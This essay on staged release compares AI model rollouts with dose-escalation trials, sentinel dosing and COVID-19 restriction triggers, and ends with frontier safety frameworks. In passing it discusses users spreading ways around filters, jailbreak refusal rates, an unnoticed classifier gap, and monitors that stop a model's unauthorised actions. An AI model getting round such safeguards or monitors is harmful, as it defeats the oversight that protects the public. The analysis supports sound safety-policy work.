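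OpenAI released the largest model after concluding that there was minimal evidence of planned misuse and that people had found many good uses for the smaller ones. It expected staging to affect mainly attackers of low or moderate skill. It also admitted that it had struggled to weigh benefits and harms before publication and had mostly been unable to learn how close others were to copying GPT-2. Two researchers at Brown University published a similar model in August, three months before OpenAI's last release.

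The partner studies are stronger evidence than the monitoring. OpenAI had not yet released the largest model, which worried it most, during the nine months of monitoring, so the lack of misuse was evidence about weaker models. The studies of credibility and detection included the largest model before the public had it.

Solaiman traces a shift after GPT-2 towards closed and limited access, especially for large companies' more powerful models. A company that keeps the weights on its own servers has less reason to release models in order of size, because it can change who has access, what the model can do and which safeguards apply, and can reverse any of these changes. The main concern has shifted from models writing convincing articles to their use in attacks on software. Stages have become much shorter. OpenAI released GPT-2 over nine months, whereas in 2026 Google took 13 days to go from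 announcing a far more capable model with restricted access to releasing it widely.

### Dose escalation

Medical researchers have formal rules for moving through a series of steps, and cancer researchers have used them the most. In a first trial of a cancer drug, they usually look for the highest dose that patients can tolerate, assuming that a higher dose does more good. They choose the series of doses beforehand. The increases often shrink as the doses rise, with the second dose 100% above the first and the next four 67%, 50%, 40% and 33% above the dose before.

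The increases in Apple's schedule for app updates do not shrink in this way, and each day's share of users is at least double the previous day's. This difference makes sense because one person's risk from a faulty app rarely depends on how many others have it, whereas the risk from a drug can rise steeply with the dose. Releasing an AI model to more people may resemble either case. It resembles the drug case if users teach each other how to get around the filters, because the risk per user then grows with the number of users.

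The best-known rule for climbing is called *3+3*. The researchers first define a *dose-limiting toxicity*, a side effect serious enough to count against the dose. Then they proceed as follows:

1. Give the dose to three patients.
2. If none of them has a dose-limiting toxicity, move up to the next dose.
3. If one has, treat three more patients at the same dose, and move up only if none of the new three is affected.
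4. If two or more patients at a dose are affected, stop climbing and choose the dose below.

In many versions of the rule, researchers also treat three more patients at the dose below if only three have received it.

Let p be the true probability that a patient has such a toxicity at a given dose. The trial moves past that dose if none of the first three is affected, or if exactly one of the first three and none of the next three is:

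P(move up) = (1 − p)³ + 3p(1 − p)² × (1 − p)³

The probability that a dose passes is about 0.91 if it seriously harms 10% of patients, 0.49 if it seriously harms 30% and 0.17 if it seriously harms 50%.

Errors accumulate over several doses. Suppose a drug's first four doses seriously affect 10%, 20%, 30% and 50% of patients, and the researchers want the 30% dose. To choose it, they have to pass the first three doses and stop at the fourth, which has a probability of 0.91 × 0.71 × 0.49 × 0.83, or about 26%. They choose too low a dose about 68% of the time and too high a dose about 5% of the time. The rule is cautious mostly because it uses so little evidence. At the third dose, for example, the researchers ignore all the results from the first two.

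The rule also almost never catches rare harms. A dose that seriously harms one patient in a hundred passes 99.9% of the time. Cancer researchers can accept this because they are looking for common side effects in people who are already very ill. An AI developer who moves on because nothing bad happened to the first group of testers is using much the same rule for harms that should be far rarer.

In 1990 John O'Quigley and colleagues proposed the *continual reassessment method*, which chooses each dose using the results from all earlier patients. Researchers set a target, such as a 30% chance of toxicity, and estimate in advance how that chance rises with dose. After each patient or small group, they update the estimated curve with Bayes' rule, the formula for revising probabilities in light of evidence. They then give the next patients the dose whose estimated toxicity is closest to the target.

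A simplified example uses the same four doses. Suppose the researchers think three curves equally likely:

| Curve | Dose 1 | Dose 2 | Dose 3 | Dose 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | 1% | 4% | 9% | 25% |
| Expected | 10% | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| Severe | 32% | 45% | 55% | 71% |

The researchers treat three patients at dose 1 and three at dose 2 without any serious toxicity. At dose 3, two of three patients have serious toxicity. Under 3+3, the researchers would abandon dose 3. Under continual reassessment, the probabilities of the mild, expected and severe curves become about 17%, 63% and 20%. The estimated toxicity is 22% at dose 2 and 31% at dose 3, so dose 3 is still closest to the target and the next three patients get it too. If two of them have serious toxicity, the probability of the severe curve rises to 39% and that of the mild curve falls to 2%. The estimated toxicity rises to 29%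 at dose 2, even though nobody else has taken that dose, and to 39% at dose 3, so the researchers go back down.

Many doctors would be uneasy about staying at dose 3 after two serious reactions in three patients. The decision relies on both the six earlier patients and the curves the researchers drew at the start. If the true curve is unlike any of those, the method can keep people at a harmful dose. Later versions therefore start at the lowest dose, forbid skipping doses on the way up, and add rules for stopping early. By comparison, 3+3 needs no statistician, and anyone can check that the staff have followed it, which probably explains much of its long popularity.

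A developer can pool evidence across stages if the stages lie on one scale. Going from 1% of users to 5% and then 20% is like raising a dose, and clean data from earlier stages can help decide the size of the next. No such scale connects inviting vetted testers to switching on web browsing. Researchers who test two drugs together have a milder version of this problem. They know that raising both doses is riskier, but not whether it is worse to raise the first drug or the second.

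### Spacing the first people

On 13 March 2006, eight healthy men in London took part in the first human trial of TGN1412, an antibody that activates immune cells called T cells. Six received the drug and two a placebo. The dose was one five-hundredth of a dose that monkeys had tolerated, so by that standard the first step was tiny. Staff gave the men their infusions about ten minutes apart. Within roughly 90 minutes of infusion, all six who received the drug had a violent immune reaction. They suffered organ failure and went into intensive care. All six survived, some with lasting injuries.

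The first symptoms took around an hour to appear. Infusions were ten minutes apart, so staff had treated all or nearly all of the group before they could learn anything from the first man. If they had waited a day after treating him, the drug would almost certainly have injured one person instead of six.

An expert group led by the immunologist Gordon Duff reviewed the case for the British government and recommended spacing out the first subjects. European regulators put similar advice into their guidelines in 2007. Researchers now commonly treat a single *sentinel* volunteer, often alongside one on placebo, and wait, typically a day, before treating the rest. The right interval depends on how fast the drug acts.

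The inquiry also led researchers choosing the first dose for drugs of this kind to consider the smallest dose likely to have any biological effect in humans, as well as what animals can tolerate. The monkeys had been a poor guide because some of their T cells lack the molecule that TGN1412 acts on. Researchers in Russia later restarted human trials at a thousandth of the London dose, and the volunteers had no such reaction.

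Limiting a step to a small group is not enough to make it safe if everyone in the group starts at once. A developer can use sentinels within a stage, for example by letting one AI agent finish a week-long task before starting a thousand others. This catches failures that appear while the agent is running, but not misuse discovered months later.

### Two ways to divide access in September 2026

OpenAI and Google each announced a model in September 2026 that could find unknown flaws in software, and at first they divided access differently.

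OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) announced on 1 September that the company's new model, Astra, was the first to reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity in its safety framework. OpenAI had already delayed parts of the model's development and release for several weeks to strengthen its safeguards. It planned to release Astra broadly but limit the most advanced cyber abilities to a small group of testers, and to give more defenders access to them later through a programme named Daybreak Blue. According to Fortune (2026), the testers included the US government and companies responsible for critical infrastructure, and OpenAI would expand access once it was confident that Astra had "the right calibration". OpenAI did not give a numerical threshold for this calibration.

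The broad release came quickly. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that on 3 September OpenAI gave the model to a limited set of organisations and promised it to paying ChatGPT customers and API developers "in the coming days". A week later, Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026) called it OpenAI's most capable broadly deployed model.

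Google announced its model Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September but at first withheld it from the public (Kavukcuoglu, 2026, *Gemini 4 Argon*). It planned to give a version without cyber guardrails to its own teams and to trusted defenders in its Fairwind Program (Zorz, 2026, *Google says Gemini 4 Argon can find and patch critical software flaws*). Google DeepMind's *Fairwind Program* lists governments, healthcare providers and telecommunications services as examples of such defenders. Everyone else was to wait while Google strengthened its safeguards and adjusted them with feedback from early testers. Paid API customers and AI Ultra subscribers were to get access next.

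On 13 October Google opened Argon to developers and businesses through the API, and to AI Ultra and AI Pro subscribers through the Gemini app and Search. Oberoi (2026), in *Gemini 4 Argon is finally here*, puts the wait for everyday users at two weeks. Google was also expanding Fairwind to hundreds more partners.

OpenAI had divided access mainly by ability and Google mainly by user. The difference matters most if a safeguard fails. Everyone with access to Astra is using a model that has the dangerous abilities, and OpenAI relies on refusals, filters and monitoring to keep most of them from using those abilities. In OpenAI's tests with *jailbreaks*, which are tricks to get past a model's safety training, Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden cyber requests, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Other safeguards may catch some of the remaining 8.5%, but a user who gets past all of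 them in effect has the same access as the testers. Ordinary users could not jailbreak Argon during its first 13 days because they had no access to it.

On the other hand, OpenAI could see within days how the public used Astra and which tricks people tried, while Google had to wait to learn this about its own model. Google's first stage was also a poor test of its second, because expert defenders used a model without cyber guardrails in the first, while a much wider range of people used one with guardrails in the second. The defenders could show Google how well the model finds and repairs flaws, but not how well the guardrails would hold against hostile users. To test the guardrails, Google relied on internal and external *red teams*, people who attack a system to find its weaknesses.

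Google's first stage makes more sense as a head start. Zorz writes that, according to Google, Argon found a critical flaw in software that hospitals use worldwide, one that earlier leading models had missed. Google did not name the software or say whether anyone had fixed the flaw. If the fix takes longer than 13 days, the hospitals depend on the guardrails to stop attackers from using Argon to find the flaw.

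Like Anthropic's Project Glasswing, Fairwind leaves out some defenders. Fried (2026), in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools*, reports that OpenAI acknowledged its limits would block some legitimate work on repairing flaws. OpenAI expected Astra's safeguards to cause more friction at launch than it ultimately wanted, and sometimes to block work unrelated to cybersecurity. By mid-October the two companies had much the same arrangement, in which the public used a model with strict safeguards and vetted defenders used one with fewer.

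### Several changes in one step

When Google opened Argon to the public, it changed both who could use the model and which safeguards applied to them. OpenAI launched Astra with new refusal training, monitoring that could follow misuse across several conversations, and a monitor that could stop the model's own unauthorised actions. If misuse rose or fell after either launch, any of the changes made at that launch could be the cause.

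Suppose a developer records 10 hacking incidents a week. It then admits a new group of customers, who would raise the number to 18 under the old filter, and in the same week installs a better filter that prevents 40% of incidents. The developer sees 18 × 0.6 = 10.8 incidents and concludes that the new customers are nearly harmless, although they increased the number of attempts by 80%. It would have seen the same rise if the new customers had caused 8% more incidents and the filter had done nothing. If the developer then admits a second group like the first without improving the filter again, incidents rise to 26 × 0.6 = 15.6.

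The simplest remedy is to make one change per stage, but this is slow, since five changes with a two-week holding period each take ten weeks. A developer that hosts its own model can often do better by assigning the changes to users at random. To study a new ability and a new filter, it can use a *factorial design*, which divides users into four groups that get neither change, the ability alone, the filter alone, or both. Comparing everyone who has the filter with everyone who doesn't gives the filter's average effect, and the same users can be regrouped to measure the ability's average effect. The four groups also show whether the filter works differently once people have the new ability. The design needs enough incidents in each group for a comparison, and it fails if users in one group affect those in another, for instance by sharing jailbreaks. It also leaves some people without a safeguard,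 which is hard to defend if the safeguard probably works.

A developer can also separate the effects of the safeguards afterwards by running stored requests through each one on its own. This shows which requests each safeguard would have stopped, but not how misusers would have adapted.

Bundling is still the better choice in several situations. A new ability and its safeguard belong in the same stage, because separating them would create a stage with the ability and no protection. The developer then measures their combined effect, which is enough if it will never offer one without the other. In an emergency, it is sensible to tighten everything at once and work out later which restrictions were unnecessary. Changes can also share a stage if the harms they could cause are easy to tell apart. For example, a developer that adds image generation and code execution together can trace a fake photograph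 to the first and a deleted database to the second.

A developer can also release many small changes together if each is probably harmless and the developer is ready to separate them when something goes wrong. Suppose there are five changes, each with a 2% chance of being harmful. The bundle has no harmful changes about 90% of the time. If the developer retests the changes one by one only after a bad result, it needs about 1.5 stages on average instead of five. If each change has a 30% chance of being harmful, the bundle has no harmful changes only 17% of the time, and bundling takes 5.2 stages on average, slightly more than testing the changes separately. Bundling also saves stages only if no change hides the harm from another, so the better filter in the earlier example should not go out in the same bundle as the new customers.

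## Setting triggers for easing and tightening: what pandemic restrictions taught

During the COVID-19 pandemic, many governments set triggers for tightening and easing restrictions, usually based on counts of cases or patients. The pandemic is the best-documented test of such triggers because officials could count the harm daily and had to act on the counts repeatedly.

### Where to put a trigger

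Suppose a region's hospitals can hold 1,000 COVID-19 patients, the number of patients doubles every 7 days, and new restrictions take 14 days to stop the rise. Officials who wait until the hospitals are full will see two more doublings, to 4,000 patients. To peak at 1,000, they have to tighten at 250. In general,

trigger = capacity × 2^(−delay ÷ doubling time)

The gap between 250 and 1,000 is a *safety margin*, left deliberately between the point where a rule is triggered and the point where officials expect harm to begin. AI developers try to leave a similar gap below their capability thresholds.

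If the officials know only that the doubling time is somewhere between 5 and 10 days, the right trigger could be anywhere from about 143 to 379. The peak number of patients then depends on both the trigger they choose and the true doubling time:

| Trigger | Peak if patients double every 5 days | Every 7 days | Every 10 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 143 | 1,000 | 570 | 380 |
| 250 | 1,740 | 1,000 | 660 |
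| 379 | 2,640 | 1,520 | 1,000 |

Only a trigger of 143 is safe across the whole range of doubling times. If the true doubling time is 10 days, though, officials who use that trigger will tighten two weeks earlier than necessary, and more than 600 beds will stay empty. A trigger of 379 could leave 1,640 patients without a bed, so most officials who don't know the doubling time would rather tighten too early.

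Uncertainty about the delay matters as much. If restrictions take 21 days to work instead of 14, the trigger in the original example falls from 250 to 125. Officials can narrow the range by measuring the doubling time as they go, and they can lower the trigger when growth speeds up. But officials have to decide while there are few patients, when the estimate of the doubling time is least reliable.

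The same arithmetic applies to an AI developer if a way around a filter spreads from user to user. If the number of people using it doubles every day and a repair takes three days, the developer has to start the repair when misuse reaches an eighth of the level it will accept.

### Why the value for easing should be lower

If officials tighten restrictions above 250 patients and ease them below 250, counts of 252, 247 and 251 on successive days will change the rules three times. Setting the easing threshold below the tightening threshold prevents this. Thermostats have a similar gap for the same reason, and engineers call it hysteresis.

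The gap between the triggers for tightening and easing also affects how long each round of restrictions lasts. Suppose that restrictions, once they work, halve the number of patients every 14 days, and that easing also takes 14 days to have an effect. If officials both tighten and ease at 250 patients, the number peaks at 1,000 and takes four weeks to fall back to 250. Restrictions last 42 days and the relaxed period 21. If they still tighten at 250 but wait until 125 to ease, restrictions last 56 days and the relaxed period 28. In both cases the peak is 1,000 and restrictions are in force two-thirds of the time, but easing at 125 means fewer rule changes and fewer patients on an average day.

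Ferguson, Laydon, Nedjati-Gilani and colleagues (2020), in *Impact of non-pharmaceutical interventions (NPIs) to reduce COVID-19 mortality and healthcare demand*, found the same pattern in a much more detailed model. Report 9, as the paper is widely known, came from Imperial College London and influenced British policy in March 2020. The model simulated individual people in homes, schools and workplaces across Great Britain over two years. Rules keeping sick people and their households at home applied throughout. Social distancing and school closures began when weekly new intensive care cases rose above an "on" trigger and ended when they fell below an "off" trigger.

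With an "on" trigger of 200 and a virus that each case passes to 2.4 others on average, the simulation projected 24,000 deaths if the "off" trigger was a quarter of the "on" trigger, 27,000 if it was half, and 30,000 if it was three-quarters. The choice of "off" trigger did not affect peak demand for beds or the share of time under restrictions.

Raising the "on" trigger from 60 to 400 cases a week increased deaths from 8,700 to 39,000 but reduced the share of time under social distancing only from 78% to 71%. That share changed little because it depends mostly on how fast infections rise and fall, while the triggers determine how many people are ill as they do so. In a blog post, *The adaptive-triggering policy*, the mathematician Timothy Gowers considered how best to choose the two triggers. *How to design virus containment policies?*, which models Germany's economy and epidemic, also supports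 low thresholds. In that model, switching between strict lockdown and full opening at high thresholds led to more deaths and greater economic loss, and made the loss harder to predict. Weak but continuous restrictions performed nearly as well as the best policies.

A good trigger cannot make up for weak restrictions. When Ferguson and colleagues simulated restrictions that left schools open, peak demand was about 10,000 intensive care beds for every trigger they tried, and Great Britain had about 5,000.

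Only low triggers are robust to uncertainty about how fast the virus spreads, although the Imperial team described triggers as robust without making that distinction. With the full set of restrictions and a trigger of 400, peak demand was 2,700 beds if each case infected 2 others and 5,600 if each infected 2.6. The simulation also assumed that people would comply as well with the fifth round of restrictions as with the first.

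### Which figures to watch

A *leading indicator* changes before most of the harm occurs, and a *lagging indicator* changes late. When infections rise, positive tests usually increase first, then hospital admissions, then patients in intensive care, then deaths.

A lagging indicator does harm because officials don't know the growth rate. If growth were perfectly steady, they could make up for the lag by setting a lower trigger. Suppose the patient counts in the first example reach officials two weeks late. The total delay is then 28 days, and the safe trigger on the reported figure could be anywhere from about 20 to 143, a sevenfold range. With up-to-date figures, the highest value was less than three times the lowest.

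An early figure can also be misleading. In *Design of COVID-19 staged alert systems to ensure healthcare capacity*, Yang, Sürer and colleagues (2021) rejected case counts because they rose and fell with the amount of testing. Deaths were a clearer sign of transmission but came several weeks late. The number of patients in hospital depended partly on how long they stayed. The researchers chose new hospital admissions, averaged over seven days, as the best compromise. Few public dashboards showed new admissions, so the city of Austin, Texas, had to start collecting the data.

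Austin began using the resulting alert system in May 2020 for an area of about 2.2 million people. Its four stages were blue, yellow, orange and red, ranging from advice on masks and distancing to an order to stay at home. To set the triggers, Yang and colleagues simulated a year of the epidemic 300 times and looked for the values that imposed the smallest social and economic burden while keeping patients within the area's 331 intensive care beds in at least 95% of runs. They treated a day in each stage as ten times as burdensome as a day in the stage below, so one day in red counted as much as a thousand in blue. These weights are a judgement, and different ones would give different triggers.

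The answer was to enter yellow at 10 admissions a day, orange at 20 and red at 120. The team then tested this rule and four others on 300 new simulations:

| Rule | Red stage begins at | Median days in red | Chance of running out of intensive care beds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four stages | 120 admissions a day | 14 | 2.7% |
| Two stages | 90 admissions a day | 65 | 1.7% |
| Four stages, protecting total hospital beds | 200 admissions a day | 0 | 20% |
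| Based on France's system | 60% of intensive care beds filled by COVID-19 patients | 39 | 38% |
| Based on Harvard reopening criteria | 25 new cases a day per 100,000 people | 42 | 0% |

Without the intermediate stages, the median time in lockdown rose from two weeks to nine. The rule based on France's system led to more time in lockdown than Austin's, and beds still ran out far more often, because intensive care fills up late. But the comparison is biased towards Austin's rule, because Yang and colleagues had optimised it for that city in the same model. They also simulated the French rule using intensive care figures alone, although the French government also looked at infection rates.

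Austin used the same value for tightening and easing, which is simpler to explain to the public than two sets of values. To keep the rules from switching back and forth, it relied on the seven-day average and a two-week holding period in each stage.

The city's experience also shows that a trigger can go out of date. In October 2020 the hospitals cut their estimate of available intensive care beds from 331 to 200, because they had more patients with other illnesses and too few staff. Yang and colleagues recalculated and found that the orange and red stages should begin earlier. The city feared undermining public trust, so it waited to announce the new triggers until admissions began to rise. It entered the red stage on 23 December, and the number of patients in intensive care peaked 20 days later, just below 200. This delay fits the two to three weeks that Ferguson and colleagues had expected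 between new restrictions and their effect on hospital figures.

By March 2021 the county that includes Austin had recorded 73 COVID-19 deaths per 100,000 people, compared with 161 in Texas as a whole. Yang and colleagues credit the alert system with part of the difference, but Austin differs from the rest of Texas in age, income and much else, so the comparison cannot show how much the system contributed.

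*Timing social distancing to avert unmanageable COVID-19 hospital surges*, an earlier study for Austin, found that its triggers still worked fairly well if future transmission differed from the forecast, but not if elderly and vulnerable people stopped sheltering. According to the study, an outbreak in a few nursing homes could also set off an unnecessary citywide lockdown.

### Easing when the effect is unknown

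When governments began to ease restrictions in spring 2020, they did not know how fast the virus would spread once people went out again. Gollier (2020), in *Pandemic economics*, found a case in which looser measures are better while the rate of spread is uncertain, although many experts argued for strict measures until it was clearer.

In this model, a government confines a share *x* of the population until the virus has almost disappeared, and wants to minimise the total burden of confinement. Confining more people is worse for them each day but ends the epidemic sooner. Let r_f be the average number of people each case infects if nobody is confined, and r_c the number if everybody is. If the government knows both, the best policy is to confine a constant share

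x = √[(r_f − 1) / (r_f − r_c)]

With r_f = 1.5 and r_c = 0.5, the best initial share is 70.7%. If r_f is instead equally likely to be 1 or 2, and the government will find out which after a first period, the best initial share falls to 66.2%. If r_f has a 90% chance of being 1 and a 10% chance of being 6, which also averages 1.5, the best initial share is 61.4%.

Gollier proved the result only for small amounts of uncertainty, though the calculations suggest that it also holds for larger ones. Gollier also admits that the model does not explain why uncertainty has this effect. The government in the model learns the true value at the same time whatever it does. The model also gives no weight to deaths and sets no limit on hospital capacity. In the hospital example, uncertainty lowered the safe trigger because having too many patients was much worse than having too few, but Gollier's model has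 no such asymmetry. According to the Stockholm School of Economics' *Optimal dynamic confinement under uncertainty and learning*, some other kinds of learning clearly call for more suppression. Gollier's result is therefore a weak reason for a government with nearly full hospitals to ease early.

Another way to limit risk is to ease restrictions for some people first. Zhao and Feng (2020), in *Staggered release policies for COVID-19 control*, simulated a population in three groups: healthy people under about 45, healthy people from 45 to 65, and anyone older or medically vulnerable. In their benchmark policy, restrictions cut everyone's contacts by about three-quarters for 120 days, and then nearly all the restrictions ended at once. In the staggered policies, the youngest group got looser rules after 20 to 50 days. Deaths were 7% to 28% lower than under the benchmark, both among the elderly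 and overall, because many younger people caught the virus and became immune while older people were still sheltering.

Releasing both the youngest and middle groups on day 60, while infections were still rising, led to a higher peak and more deaths overall than releasing only the youngest. Releasing the middle group after the peak did little harm, so a trigger based on falling infections would have been better than a fixed date.

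The benefit depends on keeping the groups apart. Zhao and Feng assumed that people in the vulnerable group had at least 90% of their contacts with one another, which is hard to achieve when many live with younger relatives or depend on younger carers. They also compared their policies with a sudden release of everybody, which is easy to improve on. *Public policy and economic dynamics of COVID-19 spread* models a gradual release of younger people once infections had fallen below 0.2% of the population, and finds no second outbreak. Older people still made up about 90% of the deaths in that model, although they remained in strict isolation. *Optimal targeted lockdowns multi group SIR model* supports targeting by age, but finds that most of the gain comes from stricter protection of older people.

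A head start for defenders is the nearest equivalent to immunity in an AI release.

### England's roadmap of 2021

In January 2021 the United Kingdom had more than 39,000 COVID-19 patients in hospital. By mid-February the number had halved and over 17 million people had received a first dose of vaccine. On 22 February the UK government's *COVID-19 Response* (2021) set out a plan to end England's third national lockdown in four steps:

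| Step | Earliest date | Main changes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 March | Schools and colleges reopen; people may meet one person from another household outdoors |
| 1, continued | 29 March | Outdoor groups of six people or two households; outdoor sport; the "stay at home" rule ends |
| 2 | 12 April | Non-essential shops, hairdressers, gyms and outdoor dining reopen |
| 3 | 17 May | Indoor dining, cinemas and hotels reopen; six people or two households may meet indoors, and up to 30 people outdoors |
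| 4 | 21 June | Nightclubs reopen; remaining legal limits on social contact end |

The government reopened schools first because it regarded lost education as the most serious harm of the lockdown. It then generally reopened outdoor activities before indoor ones, because the virus spreads much less easily outdoors. It eased restrictions across all of England at once, since infection rates were similar everywhere. This made the plan simple but left no region under the old rules for comparison.

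Before each step, ministers had to be satisfied on four points:

1. The vaccination programme was continuing successfully.
2. Vaccines were reducing hospital admissions and deaths sufficiently among the people who received them.
3. Infection rates did not risk a surge in admissions that would put unsustainable pressure on the health service.
4. New variants of the virus had not fundamentally changed the government's assessment of the risks.

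None of these tests contained a number, so they were not strictly triggers. Ministers could take account of unforeseen evidence, but outsiders could not check whether a test had been met in the way they could check Austin's admissions. The fourth test was unusual and useful because it required ministers to check whether the assumptions behind the plan still held, even if the hospital figures looked good.

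There were at least five weeks between steps. The government allowed four weeks for the effect of a step to reach the data and for scientists to analyse it, and one week to give businesses and the public notice of the next step. The exception was the second part of step 1, which came on 29 March, only two weeks before step 2. Because ministers had to give a week's notice, they decided on step 2 after seeing about one week of data. They were relying on the evidence that outdoor meetings were fairly safe.

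Waiting also made the next step safer, even if ministers learned nothing new from the data, because more people were vaccinated each week. But this made each step's effect harder to measure, because infections and admissions afterwards reflected both the looser rules and the extra vaccinations.

Steps 2 and 3 took place on the earliest possible dates, but by June the Delta variant was spreading quickly. On 14 June Prime Minister Boris Johnson postponed step 4 by four weeks, to 19 July, so that more people could get a second dose. By the new date, about two-thirds of adults had received both doses.

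When restrictions ended, infections were still high and many scientists expected them to rise. Neil Ferguson, who had led Report 9, said 100,000 cases a day were almost inevitable. Instead, reported cases roughly halved within two weeks. Researchers have suggested several reasons, including the start of the school holidays, warm weather and the end of the European football championship, which had brought crowds together indoors. An observer who only compared cases before and after step 4 would have concluded that ending restrictions reduced infections.

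### England's tiers and New Zealand's alert levels

England had tried a different system the previous autumn. From 14 October 2020 it placed each area in one of three tiers, with stricter rules in the higher ones. The government published no case rate at which an area would move up, and ministers negotiated with local leaders over the strictest tier. In Greater Manchester the talks lasted about ten days and ended without agreement. When the tiers began, England's chief medical officer, Chris Whitty, said publicly that he was not confident the basic rules of the top tier would be enough. A national lockdown replaced the tiers on 5 November. England returned to tiers in December with stricter rules, added a fourth tier before Christmas, and entered another national lockdown in January.

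The tiers had two weaknesses, and clearer triggers would have fixed only one of them. Local leaders could delay a move to a higher tier because there was no agreed trigger value. The restrictions were also too weak to stop infections rising in many areas, and Ferguson and colleagues found that no trigger prevented hospitals from overflowing in that case. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 2 Report*, published in November 2025 by its chair, Baroness Heather Hallett, similarly found that the tiers were unlikely to be effective. It also found that a short lockdown in late September or early October might have shortened or even prevented the November one.

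Regional restrictions could work. According to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 2 Report 'In Brief' summary*, Scotland quickly imposed strict local measures that autumn, infections grew more slowly, and it avoided a nationwide lockdown at that time. In Wales, advisers called for tighter restrictions on 5 October, but the government's two-week "firebreak" did not begin until 23 October. If infections doubled every two weeks, they would have more than doubled in those 18 days.

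New Zealand tightened and eased restrictions at far lower case counts. It announced a system of four alert levels on 21 March 2020 and entered level 4, the highest, four days later, with about 200 known cases and no deaths. It moved down one level at a time and reached level 1 on 8 June, when it had no known active cases. The government put Auckland back under level 3 in August 2020 after four cases in one household, and put the whole country under level 4 in August 2021 after a single case.

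In the hospital example, a trigger of one patient leaves almost ten doublings before the beds run out. Even if the number of patients doubles every five days and restrictions take two weeks to work, fewer than three of those doublings happen in the meantime. New Zealand therefore hardly needed to know how fast the virus was spreading. But such a low trigger makes sense only if a country can eliminate the virus and keep it out. New Zealand closed its border to most travellers, and people inside the country could live almost normally for long periods. The policy stopped working when restrictions failed to eliminate the Delta variant in Auckland. The government began to give up on elimination in October 2021 and replaced the alert levels in December.

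### Estimating what each restriction did

To choose which restrictions to lift first, a government needs to know how much each one contributes. Researchers estimated this after the first wave and got very different answers.

In *Estimating the effects of non-pharmaceutical interventions on COVID-19 in Europe* (2020), Seth Flaxman and colleagues worked backwards from daily deaths in 11 countries to estimate earlier infections. They assumed that transmission changed only when a government introduced a measure. They concluded that lockdowns had reduced transmission by 81%, but could not find clear separate effects for school closures, bans on events or other measures.

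Kristian Soltesz and colleagues replied in *The effect of interventions on COVID-19* (2020) that these data could not separate the effects of the measures, because most countries had introduced several of them within days of each other. Lockdown usually came last, so its estimated effect could include changes that were already under way. Transmission also fell a great deal in Sweden, which had no lockdown, and the model accounted for this by giving the ban on public events a much larger effect there than elsewhere. Vincent Chin and colleagues (2021) compared different models from the Imperial group and found that lockdown had a large effect in one and little or none in another.

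Jan Brauner and colleagues, in *Inferring the effectiveness of government interventions against COVID-19* (2021), used data from 41 countries, which had introduced measures in more varied orders. They estimated that limiting gatherings to ten people reduced transmission by about 42%, closing schools and universities by 38%, and closing most non-essential businesses by 27%. A stay-at-home order reduced it by only about 13% more. This figure is far below 81% partly because it measures what the order added to measures already in place. The margins of error were wide, and the team could not separate the effect of closing schools from that of closing universities because both had closed at nearly the same time almost everywhere.

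The estimates also applied poorly to later waves. Many of the same researchers studied Europe's second wave and found a much smaller effect from closing schools, which by then had introduced distancing and other precautions. An effect measured in April was a poor guide to what would happen if a government reversed the same measure in November.

None of these estimates fully separates the effect of the law from what people would have done anyway. *Fear, Lockdown, and Diversion* (Austan Goolsbee and Chad Syverson, 2021) used phone data to compare visits to American businesses in neighbouring areas with different rules. Visits fell by 60%, and legal restrictions accounted for only 7 percentage points of the fall. This suggests that lifting a restriction may also do little at first if people are still afraid.

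The same doubt applies to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's best-known finding, that England would have had about 23,000 fewer deaths in the first wave if lockdown had begun a week earlier, on 16 March 2020. That figure comes from a model and is too high if people's own caution was already slowing the virus before lockdown. The case for acting earlier is stronger than the exact figure because it rests on the combined effect of law and caution, which researchers could estimate much better than the effect of any one measure. The combined estimate is enough for a government deciding when to tighten everything, but choosing which restriction to lift first depends on the separate effects, about which researchers still disagree.

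## Setting capability thresholds for AI models

An AI developer ties its safeguards to tests of what a model can do, because it can't wait for a count of biological attacks the way health officials waited for hospital admissions. A *frontier safety framework* is a developer's published policy linking capability thresholds to safeguards and release decisions. Anthropic published the first one in September 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind had similar ones by May 2024.

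### From a threshold to a release decision

These frameworks began as sets of promises that, if a model reached a certain level of ability, the developer would have certain safeguards in place before going further.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* took effect on 8 July 2026, and Anthropic still listed it as current on 2 December. Its first threshold applies to models that could significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain, and then use, chemical or biological weapons with serious potential to cause a catastrophe.

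Anthropic's staff test whether a model is near this level by giving it questions and tasks in biology, and by comparing how well people do with and without its help. If they can't rule out that the model has reached the threshold, it needs AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) protections. These include *classifiers*, smaller models that scan requests and answers for dangerous content, with exemptions for vetted users. Anthropic also pays outsiders to look for ways past the classifiers, and guards the model's weights against theft. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of the policy, then decide whether the model can go ahead.

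The threshold contains no number, so someone has to decide what counts as significant help and which test results would show it. A model that answers nearly every virology question correctly may still give little help to a person who has never worked in a laboratory.

Even when the decision about the threshold is correct, the safeguards may still fail. Anthropic disclosed in August 2026 that a gap in its classifiers had gone unnoticed for eleven months, according to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) on ai.rud.is.

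### Three frameworks compared

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks three areas: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI that improves itself. In each area, a model reaches the "High" threshold if it could make existing routes to severe harm easier, and the "Critical" threshold if it could open up new ones. The third version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (September 2025) calls its thresholds Critical Capability Levels. It relies on *safety cases*, which are structured, evidence-backed arguments that a system is safe enough for a particular use.

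| | Anthropic, version 3.4 | OpenAI, version 2 | Google DeepMind, version 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abilities covered | Known and novel chemical or biological weapons; sabotage by misaligned AI; automated research | Biological and chemical weapons; cybersecurity; AI self-improvement | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; AI research; misalignment (exploratory) |
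| Internal use | Published risk analysis within 30 days of finding that a model in internal use poses significantly greater risk | At Critical, safeguards during development | Safety case before large-scale internal use at some AI research levels |
| Public release | ASL-3 protections for weapons risks; published analysis of significantly more capable models | At High, safeguards that sufficiently reduce the risk of severe harm | Safety case that the company's governance body accepts |
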